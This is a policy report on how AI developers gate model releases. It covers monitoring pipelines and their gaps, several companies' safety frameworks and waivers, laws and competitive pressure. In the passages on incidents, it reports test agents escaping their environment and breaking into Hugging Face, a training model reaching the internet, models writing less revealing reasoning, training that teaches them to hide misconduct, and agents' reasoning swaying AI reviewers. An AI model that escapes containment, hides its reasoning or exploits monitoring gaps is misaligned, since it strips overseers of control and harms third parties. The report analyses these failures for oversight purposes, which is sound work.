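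The probes might miss kinds of misconduct that OpenAI has not anticipated, so the company also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. Activity from frontier training runs and from the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the reviewer model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

A random sample lets a developer estimate how much its detector misses, but for rare dangers the estimate takes a long time. The detector in the worked example misses five dangerous exchanges a week, so a 5% sample would contain one of them about every four weeks. If the detector started missing twice as many, the developer would need months to be sure of the change.

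High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes when paging is on. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every kind of work. OpenAI pages staff at night only for frontier training, limits paging for most other activity to working hours, and has turned it off for internal Codex use. More computing power alone would not solve this, because the limit is how many false alarms people can tolerate. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would do so whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

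The version that monitors customers' use of Astra, by contrast, doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. It can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. This makes it much easier to extend to millions of users, and it is reasonable when the model has done something its user didn't want. But users who misuse the model on purpose shouldn't review their own alerts, so OpenAI needs its other safeguards for deliberate misuse.

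Accounts differ on how much external use the system covers. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it said it had added this monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. According to Diario TI's account of the October post, the monitoring leaves out some requests made through OpenAI's API. The monitor can also have less context for certain customers, because OpenAI honours agreements not to retain their data.

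OpenAI's August description and the two press accounts of its October post don't include the number of reviewers. Diario TI adds that the post gives no detection rates. The closest figure for workload is from March 2026, when OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported that the system had analysed tens of millions of sessions and produced about 1,000 alerts that needed human review, none at the highest severity. That is roughly 46 alerts a week, which two people could have read even if each alert took an hour. A public release would probably produce more alerts per session, because OpenAI's employees have little reason to misuse its models.

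Outsiders therefore can't repeat the staffing calculation for a real release. They would need the weekly number of flags, the hours reviewers spend on them, the share of alerts staff answer in time, and the share of planted test cases the system catches. A developer could publish all four without revealing how its detectors work.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

A classifier that blocks answers automatically doesn't need a reviewer for each decision, but its mistakes affect users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. According to Anthropic, an improved version still increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes its successor, acknowledges that these increases limited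 how widely the company could use the improved version.

| | First generation, improved version | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals attributed to the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Refusals in 50 million exchanges | 190,000 | 25,000 |
| Computing cost | 23.7% extra | One-fortieth of a baseline classifier's |

The middle row applies the rates to the million users in the worked example. Even the lower number would be far too high for people to check, since 25,000 refusals at five minutes each would keep 69 reviewers busy. But a mistaken refusal is only a nuisance for most users, so a developer can tolerate many more of them than false flags that take up a reviewer's time.

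*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new system uses one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. UNU, the United Nations University, instead presents the figure as a comparison with the previous generation, which added 23.7% to computation. That would imply that the new system adds only about 0.6%. The paper's abstract doesn't establish how much less computation the new system uses than the previous one.

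Most of the compute saving comes from the same design as in the worked example. A detector built on the model's internal activity uses very little compute to check every exchange and, by UNU's account, passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more. If the first stage used no compute and the second used as much per exchange as the baseline, this alone would cut compute by a factor of about 18 (1 ÷ 0.055). The rest of the fortyfold saving must come from classifiers that use less compute. The saving also helps safety directly, since a developer is more likely to run a detector on all of its traffic if it needs little compute.

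### Activity that nobody was monitoring

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began somewhere that OpenAI's monitors for model misconduct did not cover. Agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them with it. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages and that 700 took part in the attack.

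Hugging Face noticed the breach by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI's employees found the first clues in their own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. People familiar with the company's procedures said that tests sometimes produced data faster than staff could keep up with, and that the system running the tests had no monitoring by default.

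Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had left the monitors off because it had underestimated what the model could do. A developer's estimate of a model's abilities is an awkward basis for deciding what to monitor, because the developer runs tests to find out what the model can do. The tests therefore need monitoring before the results are in.

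When OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour to its improved monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first got out, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. If that is right, wider coverage would have given staff plenty of time to step in. But OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what had happened, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay. An incident in September is better evidence, though only one case, because the monitors caught it live. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

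Better coverage alone might not have been enough in July, because people had already seen warning signs. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the internet. Later the agents used one internal service so heavily that it failed. After a security investigation, OpenAI locked the service down, but staff still did not grasp the scale of the problem. The company has since admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

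The investigation afterwards also exposed a weakness in automated review. Two METR staff members and a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used AI models to help analyse records of the attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and the agents' own reasoning often swayed those models. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A reviewer like that would discard more than the 5% of true flags assumed in the worked example, and would probably do worst with agents that had a plausible excuse for their actions.

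Smaller gaps in coverage are harder to notice. METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood until 21 July. They found that the system might have failed to review about 10% of the Codex activity it was supposed to cover between May and July, Diario TI reports. In the worked example, such a gap would lower total detection from 85.5% to 77%, and the reviewers would see only slightly fewer flags. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws the testers found.

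Governments are not well placed to find such gaps either. California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use but has a single adviser to review the reports, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The article also quotes a policy researcher who thinks the law would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

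### A flag that a dozen people discussed

Monitoring can also fail after a detector has worked and people have read the flag. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations that described gun violence. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police and decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide.

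More reviewers would not have changed this outcome, because OpenAI judged that the conversations did not meet its standard for contacting the police. It would do so only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI told CityNews that it tries not to report people too readily, both for privacy reasons and because an unannounced police visit can be distressing (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

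Low precision is a reason not to report every flagged conversation to the police. Suppose one in 2,000 people whose violent conversations reach a reviewer goes on to attack someone. If the company reported all of them, the police would visit 1,999 people who would not have attacked anyone for every one who would. But a case that a dozen employees debate is presumably much more worrying than the average one, and a company could set a lower standard for reporting such cases.

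The attacker also evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. Once a developer bans a dangerous user, it can no longer see what that person is doing unless it can recognise them when they come back.

OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, strengthen its rules for contacting the police, and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, DW reported. British Columbia sued the company in September for failing to notify the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). The capability thresholds cover different dangers from conversations about gun violence,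 but a gate that relies on monitoring has the same weakness, because a high detection rate helps little if staff do nothing about true flags. The developer has to decide before the release how its staff will respond to them.

### Models that reveal less to their monitors

A monitoring system can become less effective when the developer starts using it on a new model, even if its staff, coverage and rules stay the same. Much automated review relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI calls a model more monitorable when its reasoning and actions let monitors detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour more reliably. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that OpenAI's own tests found a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. Astra has more control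 over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

In the worked example, a less monitorable model lowers the share of true flags that the automated reviewer keeps. If that share falls from 95% to 60%, total detection drops from 85.5% to 54%, but the number of flags that people receive only falls from 543 a week to 527, because almost all of them were false anyway. The human reviewers would be about as busy as before and would answer just as quickly, so the company could not tell from their daily figures that its two automated stages were missing 23 dangerous exchanges a week instead of seven.

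A developer can test a monitoring system by running known cases through it and counting how many it catches. OpenAI does this with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. In these tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors based on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, though OpenAI says this was partly because it had tuned the instructions for Sol. The choice of model therefore affects how much a monitor catches, and a developer should repeat the tests before relying on a cheaper model.

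Monitoring can also rely less on what the model writes. Network logs record a connection whatever the model writes about it in its reasoning, and activation probes measure the model's internal activity directly. But logs often show misconduct only after it has started, whereas written reasoning can reveal a plan beforehand.

Lowering a model's reward during training whenever a monitor finds misconduct in its reasoning may teach it to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up, and OpenAI says it has observed this. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example sets off a monitor, and keeps the example in the training data. Training may then continue to reward the behaviour the monitor found, so OpenAI has to discourage it by other means, such as better reward models.

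## Who can open, change or waive a gate

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether the evidence from testing, early access and monitoring is good enough for a release, and at Anthropic the chief executive and one other officer decide together. The same people also have a large say in what a gate's wording means and when it changes, so they can usually waive it without openly breaking a rule.

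### Decision rights at the three companies

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff experts, who draft a risk report for colleagues to criticise |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can stop them | The board, which can reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary if marginal risk plays a major role |
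| Who hears about it | The board's safety committee, employees who ask for a summary, and the public for major releases | The board, the trust, at least 200 employees in full, and the public with redactions |
| Who changes the policy | The chief executive, on the group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the trust |

OpenAI's advisory group reviews the test results and recommends whether to deploy, but it has no veto. The chief executive appoints its chair and its members, who serve for one year at a time. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the group's output guidance.

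If the group finds a model's safeguards too weak, the chief executive can still accept the remaining risk and launch it. The board can reverse that decision, but the framework sets no waiting period, so the board might act only after the launch. A late reversal still helps if the model runs on OpenAI's servers, because the company can switch it off, but it would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

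Outsiders don't necessarily learn whether the group agreed with a decision. When OpenAI announced that Astra was safe enough to release, it wrote that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's safety overview two days later names who approved the release. It is also disputed whether the team that does the assessing still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

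At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and whose members own no Anthropic shares. The officer also decides what the policy means, proposes changes to it, and receives reports of violations. To limit this concentration of power, Anthropic lets staff report violations to another executive instead, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

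Anthropic gives the board and the trust more power when it justifies a release by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. If that argument "plays a major role", both bodies must approve the risk report. But Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release, so a model could reach customers before the board votes. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't require the board to approve that analysis. The policy also doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. GovAI suggested a simpler rule that would require the board to approve every deployment above a certain level of capability.

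The equivalent roles at Google DeepMind are harder to identify. The AI Track's *Google Publishes 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* lists a launch review and an "AGI Futures Council" among the company's governance forums. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". These descriptions don't establish who makes the final decision or who could overrule that person.

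### Pointing to a rival's weaker safeguards

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in a risk category and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that category. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

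OpenAI's reason is that its own caution can achieve less when another company has released a dangerous model. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, those OpenAI refuses will mostly just use the other model.

The promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's offers little protection by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards fail on 5% of days and the rival's on 20%, independently of each other. An attacker who can use either model gets help on 24% of days (1 − 0.95 × 0.80). If OpenAI loosened its safeguards until they failed on 19% of days, they would still be stronger than the rival's, but the attacker would get help on 35% of days. The protection the clause gives therefore depends on how OpenAI interprets a "meaningful" increase.

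Marginal risk is also a poor guide when several companies reason this way. Suppose each company's safeguards fail independently on 10% of days. The first model gives the attacker help on 10% of days, the second adds 9 percentage points, and the fifth adds only 6.6. Each new company can truthfully claim to add less risk than the one before, yet with five models the attacker gets help on 41% of days.

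Critics see this as a general weakness of rules that companies write for themselves. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that such a system "will converge on the weakest rules". The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies.

The clause permits a waiver, but OpenAI did not cite it in its announcements about Astra. If OpenAI uses the clause and gives the promised public notice, outsiders will at least know about the waiver. The advisory group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't attach the clause's conditions to that ordinary judgement, so a rival's release could influence it without any announcement.

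### Narrowing a standard just before it applied

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic reduced the range of attackers that its level 3 security standard had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

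Anthropic argued that guarding against biological threats did not require protection against these people. It was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it considered more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Only a few employees might be capable of stealing the model, so Anthropic thought they did not significantly affect the risk.

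Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected at the time that a company shouldn't lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic's argument also has a gap, because the number of employees who could steal the model doesn't limit how many people could use it afterwards. One thief could publish the weights, and Anthropic couldn't recall them, whereas it can repair a jailbreak, often within days. Theft could therefore be much less likely than a jailbreak and still account for a good part of the risk.

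The change was a waiver if Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard, because it let a release go ahead without a condition that the gate had set. If Anthropic could have met the standard, it only dropped a precaution that it considered unhelpful. In its changelog, Anthropic explains why it found the old wording too broad, but not whether it had satisfied that wording. The date makes a waiver the more natural reading. A company could avoid this suspicion by freezing a standard once it expects a model to trigger it, or by having an outsider certify that it already met the old version.

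### Withdrawing the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would stop training or deploying a model if it couldn't keep the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research.

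Anthropic also argued that the old rule distorted its judgement. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers had assumed. According to GovAI, even the first version of its policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any competitor that had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and GovAI notes that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

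Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay models that pass the automated-research threshold, but only in two competitive situations. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their standard of safety. Neither promise applies in the more likely case that some competitors are close to having such a model and not all of them are careful. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

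GovAI worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to accept a real loss. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk while justifying the release would attract less attention. GovAI still preferred that Anthropic change its promise openly rather than keep it and either fall behind or use the escape clause, which would have encouraged the company to understate its marginal risk.

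Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so dropping the promise to pause repealed the gate for future models more than it waived the gate for a particular one. The same rewrite also changed the rules on automated research, and that change was closer to a waiver. The previous policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that the risks were acceptable once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the promise to make that case, when Anthropic was already struggling to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. GovAI notes that the new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

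Rewriting a framework can also remove a whole category of risk from it. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework because it considered the risks outside the framework's definition of severe harm and thought many of them needed society-wide solutions. A critic replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society could not handle the level of persuasion described in OpenAI's previous Critical threshold. OpenAI moved persuasion to its usage policies, so a future model's persuasive ability alone, however strong, would no longer block its deployment under the framework.

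### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model belonged in that tier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model in that tier. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of deploying the model without them.

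OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the document released with the model. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the advisory group, that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

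Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. The group argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The text mostly supports the critics. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but the column of required safeguards doesn't make it a condition. An appendix also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that can satisfy the misalignment standard, which would make little sense if the standard applied only to autonomous models. OpenAI could have used its evidence to argue that the model met the standard. By arguing instead that the standard didn't apply, it avoided having to show that imperfect tests were good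 enough.

This case should be called a waiver. OpenAI may have believed its interpretation, but that interpretation removed a condition the text imposed, and the public learned of it only at launch.

The question came up again in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after operating independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical tier, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for doubt, because the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer directly but promised a report after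 a review overseen by its board's safety committee.

Whoever chooses the date of a finding also chooses when the duty begins. OpenAI suspected on 7 August that Astra, a different model, was Critical, but formally designated it only on 1 September, four days after restarting its largest training run. The promise to halt applied only until OpenAI had set certain standards, and by 1 September it had set them. The company had accepted real delays in the meantime, so the timing isn't good evidence of bad faith.

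A numerical limit leaves less room for interpretation, which makes a waiver easier to spot. In August 2025, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher reports that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This reasoning resembles OpenAI's, but here anyone could compare the model's score with the 50% limit.

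### Whether Deep Think was a new model

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new evaluations.

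According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is based on those evaluations and covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and manipulation. When the group asked again, Google said that it had run further safety evaluations and that they supported the release.

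Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with separate safety documentation. The critics inferred that the new Deep Think had been running on this model all along. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) partly supports them by describing the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it does not establish which model users had during the week in between.

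Google's promise did not depend on the answer. More time to reason can make a model perform much better even if its weights are unchanged, and a jump from 31.1% to 84.6% is a material increase by any ordinary reading. A high score on abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it is a good reason to repeat the safety tests.

This is the weakest of the five cases because the public evidence doesn't show whether Google ran adequate new tests before 12 February. Google waived the condition if it relied on the November tests, but if it ran adequate new ones, it kept the central part of its promise and failed only to document them publicly. Developers could prevent similar disputes by naming someone in their frameworks to decide whether an update counts as new. OpenAI gives that decision to its advisory group, and its framework covers updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability.

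### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to publish a framework, to follow it, or to withhold a dangerous model. The duty to withhold most resembles a gate, because a developer can satisfy the publishing duty with a weak framework, and the duty to follow the framework only holds the developer to promises it chose to make.

| Law | Publish | Follow | Withhold | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
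| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No separate duty | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Removed by amendment | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | A summary, where necessary | Yes, for companies that sign the code | Yes under the code, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

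SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework and about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only California's attorney general can seek the fines. In February the attorney general's office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. In Johnston's summary, developers must still adopt a plan of their choice and "communicate honestly about it".

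New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that banned the release of a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments removed the ban, brought most of the text into line with California's, and lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

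The European Union comes closest to a legal gate. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out a way to comply. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it.

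The fines differ greatly in size. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at almost $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, a $1 million fine under SB 53 would equal about 26 minutes' revenue, while a fine of 3% of turnover would be about $600 million, or 11 days' revenue. An SB 53 fine is therefore unlikely to outweigh the value of an earlier launch, though a public finding that a company had broken its promises might harm it more.

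### Separate documents for the regulators

Companies can also limit their legal duties by choosing which document to designate as their framework under the law. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. California requires companies to follow their frameworks, so the state may be able to enforce this promise, although OpenAI judges what is acceptable.

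Two important promises appear in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but not in its legal framework: to halt development when a model reaches Critical, and to meet the requirement for misalignment safeguards that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If the same dispute arose today, California would find it harder to argue that OpenAI had broken its legal framework. It could still argue that OpenAI had made a misleading statement, since OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices.

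Anthropic similarly split its commitments into two documents shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the gravest risks rather than cover every legal obligation. That is a sensible reason to have two documents, but it doesn't explain why the legally binding one should contain weaker promises.

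SB 53 leaves the details to companies. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, considers this flexibility a strength because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to set the best standards. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers shouldn't write technical standards, but would give the job to independent bodies under government supervision, as the United States does with accounting rules. Such a body could have ruled on the disputed wording before GPT-5.3-Codex reached users.

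### Washington's direct control over access

The US government has intervened directly in releases without a general law on frontier models. In April it opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, and in June it ordered a brief suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that, by July, the government was deciding which companies could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, the government now had to approve the membership lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed.

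If a government must approve each customer for a model, the company can't waive that gate by reinterpreting its own policy. But approving a customer is different from judging that the model's safeguards work. A government might approve a power company because its security is good, or because it wants that company to have the model first. Unless officials publish their criteria, outsiders can't tell which reason applied or whether the government has waived its own rule.

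The White House has shown less interest in general duties. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 it recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. If Congress agreed, state law would no longer require companies to follow their frameworks, but officials could still influence particular releases.

### Lawsuits and European investigations

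The courts have only begun to consider whether companies were careless. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. If they won, the court could impose a much broader halt than any company's framework does.

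The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could restrict a model on the market but would have little power over the tests a developer runs before deciding to release it.

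## Commercial pressure on the release decision

A developer starts losing money as soon as it holds back a finished model. If it releases the model with weak safeguards, any harm would probably come later, if at all, and fall mostly on other people. The executives who can waive a gate therefore have a financial reason to do so, even if they take the danger seriously.

### The price of four weeks

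Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion a quarter, about twice Anthropic's rate in early 2026, and a new model would account for a tenth of that. A quarter has 13 weeks, so a four-week delay costs

$10 billion × 0.1 × 4/13 ≈ $308 million

or about $11 million a day. This is revenue, not profit, and the real loss would be smaller if customers kept paying for the older model in the meantime. It would be larger if a competitor launched first. A company that permanently lost 2% of its revenue to a rival would lose $200 million every quarter, and within two quarters that would exceed the cost of the delay itself.

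The table compares the delay with the largest fines this developer could face under the laws described earlier.

| Law | Largest fine | Delay of the new model that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 2 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | $3 million for a later violation | About 6½ hours |
| European Union | 3% of turnover, here $1.2 billion | About 16 weeks |

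A company would also discount a fine by the chance of having to pay it. The European fine outweighs a four-week delay only if the company thinks it has more than a 26% chance of paying the maximum (308 ÷ 1,200). Even if the company were certain to pay, the Californian fine would outweigh the delay only if the state proved more than 300 violations.

The company could also lose customers and lawsuits after a disaster, but probably much less than the disaster would cost everyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four weeks of repairs to the safeguards would remove a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage. The repairs would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, well above their $308 million cost. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the repairs would save it an expected $100 million, so it would do better by launching. It would have to bear 31% of the damage for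 waiting to pay off. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so its share of the damage tends to shrink as the possible disaster grows.

Competition can make a model's danger seem irrelevant to the decision to release it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hits both the winner and the loser of a race.

If a company expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model anyway, catastrophe seems just as likely whether or not the company releases its own, so only the benefit of being first affects its decision. This reasoning applies better to a race to build a single decisive system than to ordinary launches, where each additional model with weak safeguards adds some risk.

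### A race in which caution is slow

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

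Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

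*s* = µ/(*en*)

The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1, where a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all teams know everyone's |
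|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

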